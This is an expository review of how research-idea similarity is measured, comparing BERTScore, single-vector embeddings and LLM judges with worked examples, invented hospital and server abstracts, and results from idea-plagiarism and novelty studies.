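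Researchers use similar definitions. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look for copied ideas and reserved the highest score for a one-to-one mapping between methods. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, told an LLM judge that two papers have the same idea only if both the problem and the approach are substantially the same. A shared topic, dataset or family of techniques isn't enough. Neither definition requires the claims to match, so a paper reporting that a method works and one reporting that it fails could count as having the same idea.

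Whether two texts share an idea also depends on how much detail counts as part of the mechanism. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) discusses ideas for washing clothes with less water, including one that uses pressurized carbon dioxide and another that uses near-critical water. People tend to judge these two as similar because both clean with a pressurized fluid, but a stricter reader could object that the choice of fluid is the whole idea.

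Before comparing two texts, researchers need to decide how much detail the texts must share to count as the same idea. *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses two LLM judges with different standards. The looser judge accepts a plausible proposal with the same research direction and type of contribution as the target paper. The stricter one also requires the same central object and the same defining mechanism or organizing principle. One proposal passed the stricter judge because it described a shared infrastructure of skills organized by an ontology, as the target paper did, even though it didn't mention that the original system created skills from GitHub repositories.

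### Shared words and shared mechanisms

Here are three invented abstracts:

| | Abstract |
|---|---|
| A | Some emergency departments are overcrowded in the evening while others nearby are half empty. We send patients with minor injuries the current waiting time at each hospital, so that they can choose a quieter one. In a trial at six hospitals, the average wait fell. |
| B | Some emergency departments are overcrowded in the evening while others nearby are half empty. We send nurses from the quieter hospitals to the busier ones, so that patients with minor injuries get treatment sooner. In a trial at six hospitals, the average wait fell. |
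| C | Jobs pile up on a few servers in a cluster while the rest sit idle. Each machine broadcasts the length of its queue, and clients with less urgent requests pick a shorter one. In tests on web traffic, mean latency dropped. |

A and B have the same topic, but A moves the patients and B moves the staff. A and C come from different fields, but their parts correspond:

| Part | A | C |
|---|---|---|
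| Problem | Some hospitals are full while others have room | Some servers are full while others are idle |
| Mechanism | Publish waiting times so that less urgent patients go elsewhere | Publish queue lengths so that less urgent requests go elsewhere |
| Claim | The average wait falls | The average delay falls |

B contains 36 of A's 45 words, or 80%. C contains only 11, or 24%, all small words such as "the" and "with". Suppose each word is one token, and A's words have a best-match similarity of 0.97 if they also occur in the other text and 0.85 if they don't. With A as the reference, recall is 0.946 for B and 0.879 for C. For C to match B's recall, the 34 words of A that it lacks would need an average best-match similarity of about 0.94, so "hospital" and "machine" would have to be almost as similar as two uses of the same word.

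With a real model, synonyms such as "mean" for "average" would raise C's score somewhat. But most of the words in an abstract describe the subject, the setting and the test, and only a few describe the mechanism. Token vectors also reflect how words are used, and "patients" and "requests" rarely appear in the same contexts.

A more basic obstacle is that A and C share a relation among several parts (patients are to hospitals as requests are to servers), and BERTScore does not check whether its matches form a consistent mapping.

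*Toward Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar problem with using embeddings to find related papers. It argues that cosine distance can't distinguish a paper that uses "mechanism" for a step in a circuit solver from one that uses it for a transformation of image features. This is slightly overstated for contextual embeddings, which give the two uses different vectors. But the words that A and B share mean the same thing in both texts, so context helps little.

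### Experts choosing the odd one out

*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic measures agree with experts on how similar the ideas in texts are. People find it hard to rate similarity consistently on a scale, so the researchers showed the experts three texts about the same source and asked which differed most in content.

One task used comments that teachers and language models wrote about students' mathematical reasoning in lesson transcripts. Ten math educators made 640 choices based on what each comment said about the students' understanding. The other task used feedback from teachers and models on 18 student essays. Seven English teachers made 458 choices based on the revisions the feedback requested. The texts averaged about 140 words.

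The researchers tested BLEU, topic models, LLM judges and 16 embedding models, including Sentence-BERT, SimCSE, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and OpenAI's ada. The embedding models represented each text as a single vector. The researchers didn't test BERTScore, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

The table shows the Hellinger distance between each method's predictions and the experts' choices. The distance ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.

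| Method | Math reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embedding models (range) | 0.650–0.653 | 0.481–0.490 |
| Better of two topic models | 0.619 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The embeddings seem to do no better than guessing on math and hardly better on essays. But the comparison is unfair to them, because a cosine doesn't directly identify an odd one out. The researchers converted the three similarities among the texts into probabilities:

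P(x is the odd one out) = 1 − (sum of x's similarities to the other two) / (sum of all three similarities)

Suppose texts 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.95, and both have a cosine of 0.85 with text 3. Text 3 is clearly the odd one out by these cosines, but the formula gives it a probability of only 36% (1 − 1.70/2.65). If the experts chose text 3 every time, the distance would still be 0.633, compared with 0.650 for guessing. Scores in a narrow band therefore look barely better than guessing on this measure, even when they rank the texts correctly.

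The judge's results also depend on the format. When GPT-4.1 scored pairs and the researchers converted its scores with the same formula, it did slightly worse than the better topic model on math and about as well as BLEU on essays.

An earlier version of the study, *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2025), avoided the conversion problem by ranking all pairs of texts by similarity and measuring how well each method's ranking agreed with the experts'. LLM judges that chose the odd one out had rank correlations 9% to 30% higher than those of the word-based and vector-based methods. The published version, which uses the Hellinger distance, reports an improvement of 11% to 18%. The judges still do better when rankings are compared, which is the fairer test, but their advantage isn't overwhelming.

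Writing style may explain part of it. Nam and colleagues took two math comments that the embeddings rated as very different from the others and rewrote them more formally without changing their content. The similarity scores of five embedding models rose by between 17% and 82%, while those of two LLM judges changed by 5% or less. Two comments are a tiny sample, but the result fits the earlier finding that learners' sentences with five errors could score higher than correct translations written in a different style.

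The judges were also far from perfect. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority choice on 71% of the math triplets that experts found easy and 44% of the difficult ones, where guessing would give 33%. An appendix to the same paper gives 73% and 35% instead. Newer models may do better.

### How well BERTScore ranks predicted papers

PreScience, the benchmark in which models predict research papers, provides more direct evidence. For each of ten real papers, five annotators ranked ten other texts by how similar their ideas were to those in the real abstract. The texts were models' predictions and the influential references on which the predictions were based. Most were therefore on roughly the right topic, so the annotators had to compare the ideas.

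Kendall's correlation with the human rankings was 0.27 for ROUGE-L and 0.40 for BERTScore. The annotators' average correlation with one another was 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means ROUGE-L ordered about 64% of the pairs the same way a person did, BERTScore 70%, and another person 77%. BERTScore evidently reflects something about ideas, at least among texts on one topic, and some of its errors are on pairs that people disagree about.

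The test provides little evidence about ideas that cross fields, because all the candidates started from the paper's own references. It is also small. Ajith and colleagues describe it as 250 rankings, although five people and ten papers would give 50 ranked lists. The annotators also helped write the study.

### An LLM judge with built-in anchors

Ajith and colleagues developed their own metric, LACER, because very different predictions got similar scores from BERTScore and the other existing metrics. LACER is the LLM judge behind the 1-to-10 ratings in the PreScience results, and it agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The prompt contains five series of example texts, which the researchers built as follows:

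1. They took a real paper and one of its influential references. The reference, which is related but clearly different work, is the example of a 1.
2. A paraphrase of the real paper is the example of a 10.
3. GPT-5 wrote eight texts in between, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the type of contribution.

In one series, the target is a surveillance system for Indian cities that recognizes people's clothing and accessories. The example of a 1 is the paper on PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. The example of a 5 is a system that tags clothing and accessories in video from many city cameras. The example of a 7 adapts the recognition to Indian clothing.

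LACER's anchors resemble the floor and ceiling of a BERTScore, since both use a related paper at the bottom and a paraphrase at the top. But the floor and ceiling are measured averages, while the anchors are only examples in a prompt, which the judge may not follow. In the earlier results, random influential references averaged 4.31 instead of 1. Many references are probably much closer to their paper than PyTorch is to the surveillance system.

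LACER therefore also needs a measured floor. With a floor of 4.31 and a ceiling of 10, the position formula converts GPT-5's average of 5.64 to (5.64 − 4.31) / (10 − 4.31), or 0.23, even though 5.64 is more than half of 10. GPT-4o's 4.71 becomes 0.07.

Readers also can't tell from a score in the middle of the scale what matches. A text could get a 6 for describing the right problem with the wrong mechanism, or for applying the right mechanism to a different problem.

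### Ideas copied in new words

Gupta and Pruthi's study shows what happens when a text keeps an idea but changes the words. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents and actively search for earlier work with the same content. The documents were 36 new proposals, four proposals that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

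The experts gave a 5 if the whole method corresponded to one or two earlier papers, and a 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier works. The researchers then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm each case. After these checks, seven documents had a 5 and five had a 4, together 24% of the total. Including cases where the researchers couldn't reach the authors, the share was 36%.

In one of the published examples, a paper proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same method but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. The earlier study's reviewers did not identify the match, but they were assessing novelty rather than searching for sources.

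Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to expect plagiarism may have biased them, and source authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points. The confirmed figures take this into account. But they didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do.

To test automatic detectors, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 existing papers as new proposals. They tested OpenScholar and Turnitin on only 36 of these because those tests were manual.

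| Detector | Cases detected |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching the database Semantic Scholar | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching Semantic Scholar | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% |

OpenScholar was the only detector that searched with embeddings. It looks for the nearest of 237 million embedded passages and also uses keyword and web searches. Among the proposals with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, it suggested the true source for only one. Turnitin matches text, and the Semantic Scholar method uses a language model to write search queries and compare the proposal with the papers found.

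The models did much better when they had the source paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. But every proposal in the test was a disguised copy, so a detector that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore doesn't show how often the models would label original work as copied. The results also don't show how well BERTScore would do, because it can only compare a proposal with a source that someone has already found.

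### Comparing ideas part by part

Another approach is to extract the parts of each idea and compare them separately. Ajith and colleagues first tried this with a metric called FacetScore. A language model extracted each paper's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and type of contribution, then rated the similarity of each part on a five-point scale. The final score was the average of these ratings.

They dropped FacetScore because LACER agreed significantly better with the annotators. FacetScore's equal weighting may have been one of its problems. If two papers get a 5 for purpose, evaluation and type of contribution but a 1 for mechanism, the average is 4 out of 5, even though the papers propose different solutions.

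Zhong and colleagues' benchmark compares proposals that AI wrote from literature up to 2025 with human-written papers published in 2026. A language model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It leaves out the results and any names the authors coined, such as the name of a new system. A judge then decides for each heading whether the two summaries match. The benchmark gives more weight to the parts that papers seldom share.

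If p is the share of human papers that match at least one of the five human papers most similar to them on a given part, the weight of that part is:

w = −log₂ p

This is the idf formula with a different base, applied to parts of an idea instead of tokens. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields covered, the published shares give these weights:

| Part | Human papers with a match | Weight |
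|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 42.58% | 1.23 |
| Problem | 28.32% | 1.82 |
| Research plan | 7.21% | 3.79 |
| Approach | 3.99% | 4.65 |

The type of contribution, which most papers share, has a weight of only about 0.07, judging by the published average for all five parts. A proposal with the same type, problem and motivation as a human paper would therefore score 0.27 (3.12 / 11.56), compared with 0.60 if the parts had equal weights. A proposal that matches only the approach would score higher, at 0.40, because that match is rarer.

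The benchmark contains real pairs that resemble the two hospital abstracts. One human paper is about language models that divide their parameters into "experts" and lose time when they fetch an expert from slower memory. Its method retrains the component that selects experts so that it reuses recent ones more often. One AI proposal leaves the model unchanged and tries to predict which experts it will need. Another retrains the selection component to reuse experts. The judge matched both proposals with the paper on problem and motivation, but only the second on approach.

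AI proposals matched human papers on problems and motivations much more often than on approaches and plans. An overall similarity score would have obscured this difference.

Yang and colleagues also separate the core of an idea from its supporting parts, and they describe each part by its purpose, mechanism and implementation. Two laundry ideas may both use tiny bubbles but clean by different mechanisms. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away, while in the other, ultrasound makes them vibrate and shake it loose. The program embeds each description separately and gives most weight to core parts and mechanisms. In an evaluation with 12 experts, its agreement with their judgments was 31% better than the embedding baseline's. Since this method still uses embeddings, much of the problem seems to come from embedding whole texts, where the few words about the mechanism are outnumbered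 by words about everything else.

### The limits of LLM judges

The computation needed to judge every pair grows quickly with the number of ideas. A set of 1,000 ideas contains 499,500 pairs. Yang and colleagues' method uses a language model only once per idea, or 1,000 times, because it compares the ideas with ordinary vector calculations.

Judges can also be inconsistent. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts may differ between runs with the same settings, or when the order of the items changes. Zhong and colleagues ran their judge five times on the same 40 pairs, and the runs agreed 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the part. Repeating a judgment helps only if the rule for combining the verdicts is sensible. By default, *Priced Guidance* runs its stricter judge three times and accepts a proposal if it passes at least once. If the judge wrongly passed a bad proposal 5% of the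 time and the runs were independent, this rule would accept that proposal 14% of the time.

Replacing the judge can change the scale of the scores. When Ajith and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as a second judge, its averages correlated at 0.97 with GPT-5's. But this includes the paraphrases, which both judges scored far above everything else. Across the eight language models alone, the correlation is about 0.76. Their averages ranged from 4.74 to 5.66 with GPT-5 as the judge and from 4.44 to 4.74 with Claude. A cut-off of 5 would therefore accept seven of the eight models with GPT-5 and none with Claude. Commercial models also change or get withdrawn, so a later study may not be able to reproduce the scores.

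Bias is harder to measure. A judge's judgments can depend on style or the wording of the prompt, and may be more favorable to texts from its own model family. *Priced Guidance* uses a judge that generated none of the proposals, which removes the most obvious source of bias. When Nam and colleagues added background about the essay task to GPT-4.1's prompt, its distance from the experts rose from 0.374 to 0.455, and it lost most of its advantage over the other methods.

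LACER gives paraphrases a perfect 10. This is partly a strength in a test of shared ideas, because rewording shouldn't lower the score. But the scale can't distinguish a close paraphrase from a looser statement of the same idea if both get a 10. It isn't known whether two independent papers with the same idea would score that high.

LLM judges therefore need to be checked against human judgments. Three annotators checked Zhong and colleagues' judge on the 40 pairs. It agreed with their majority on 87.5% of problems and approaches, 72.5% of research plans and 70% of motivations. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the 87.5% figure is wide, from about 74% to 95%, and all the pairs came from one field. Nam and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to sort texts before human review, not to replace it.

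### Embeddings as a first filter

Embeddings are much more useful for finding pairs that deserve a closer look. A program computes one vector per document and can then compare any two documents almost instantly. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) did this with proposals to use a scientific instrument. The two proposals with the highest similarity were on the same topic but from different investigators, an overlap that a reviewer reading them one at a time could easily have missed.

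Zhong and colleagues combine embeddings with a keyword search. Each method ranks the documents, and a document in position r gets 1/(60 + r) points from each ranking. The judge then compares the idea only to the five documents with the most points. For 1,000 ideas, the judge makes at most 5,000 comparisons instead of 499,500.

*HindSight* (2026) relies more heavily on embeddings. To see whether generated ideas anticipated later papers, it retrieves the 20 nearest papers for each idea and sets a cut-off at a cosine of 0.96. With its embedding model, AI papers tend to have cosines between 0.91 and 0.98, so the cut-off falls within a very narrow band. A pair above it may still share only a topic, so it would be safer to treat such pairs as candidates for a judge or an expert to check.

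Single-vector embeddings suit this job better than BERTScore. For two texts of 100 tokens each, BERTScore computes 10,000 cosines, while a single-vector model computes one. BERTScore could still help reorder a short list of candidates.

No later step can recover a document that the filter misses. The server abstract would probably never reach a judge checking the hospital abstract, because hundreds of other hospital papers would rank above it. A search for ideas across fields could instead start from short descriptions of the mechanism with the field's vocabulary removed, such as "publish the load at each location so that flexible demand moves to a less busy one". Yang and colleagues' results suggest this could work, although their experiments compared ideas for the same design problem.

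### A direct test with three texts

Researchers can adapt the three-text test for altered copies to check whether a metric detects shared ideas. Each set, like the abstracts above, needs a reference, a text that describes the same mechanism in different vocabulary, and a text on the same topic that describes a different mechanism. The metric passes if it gives the text with the same mechanism the higher score.

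As with the reference pairs for a ceiling, experts should check the texts, and the texts should be similar in length and format. The sets should also vary in how much the texts' vocabulary differs, because BERTScore may pass when both ideas come from one field and fail when they come from two. The same sets can test an LLM judge if the order of the texts is varied. If BERTScore gives the wrong text the higher score most of the time, as it probably would with the hospital and server abstracts, a higher score is evidence of shared vocabulary rather than a shared idea.
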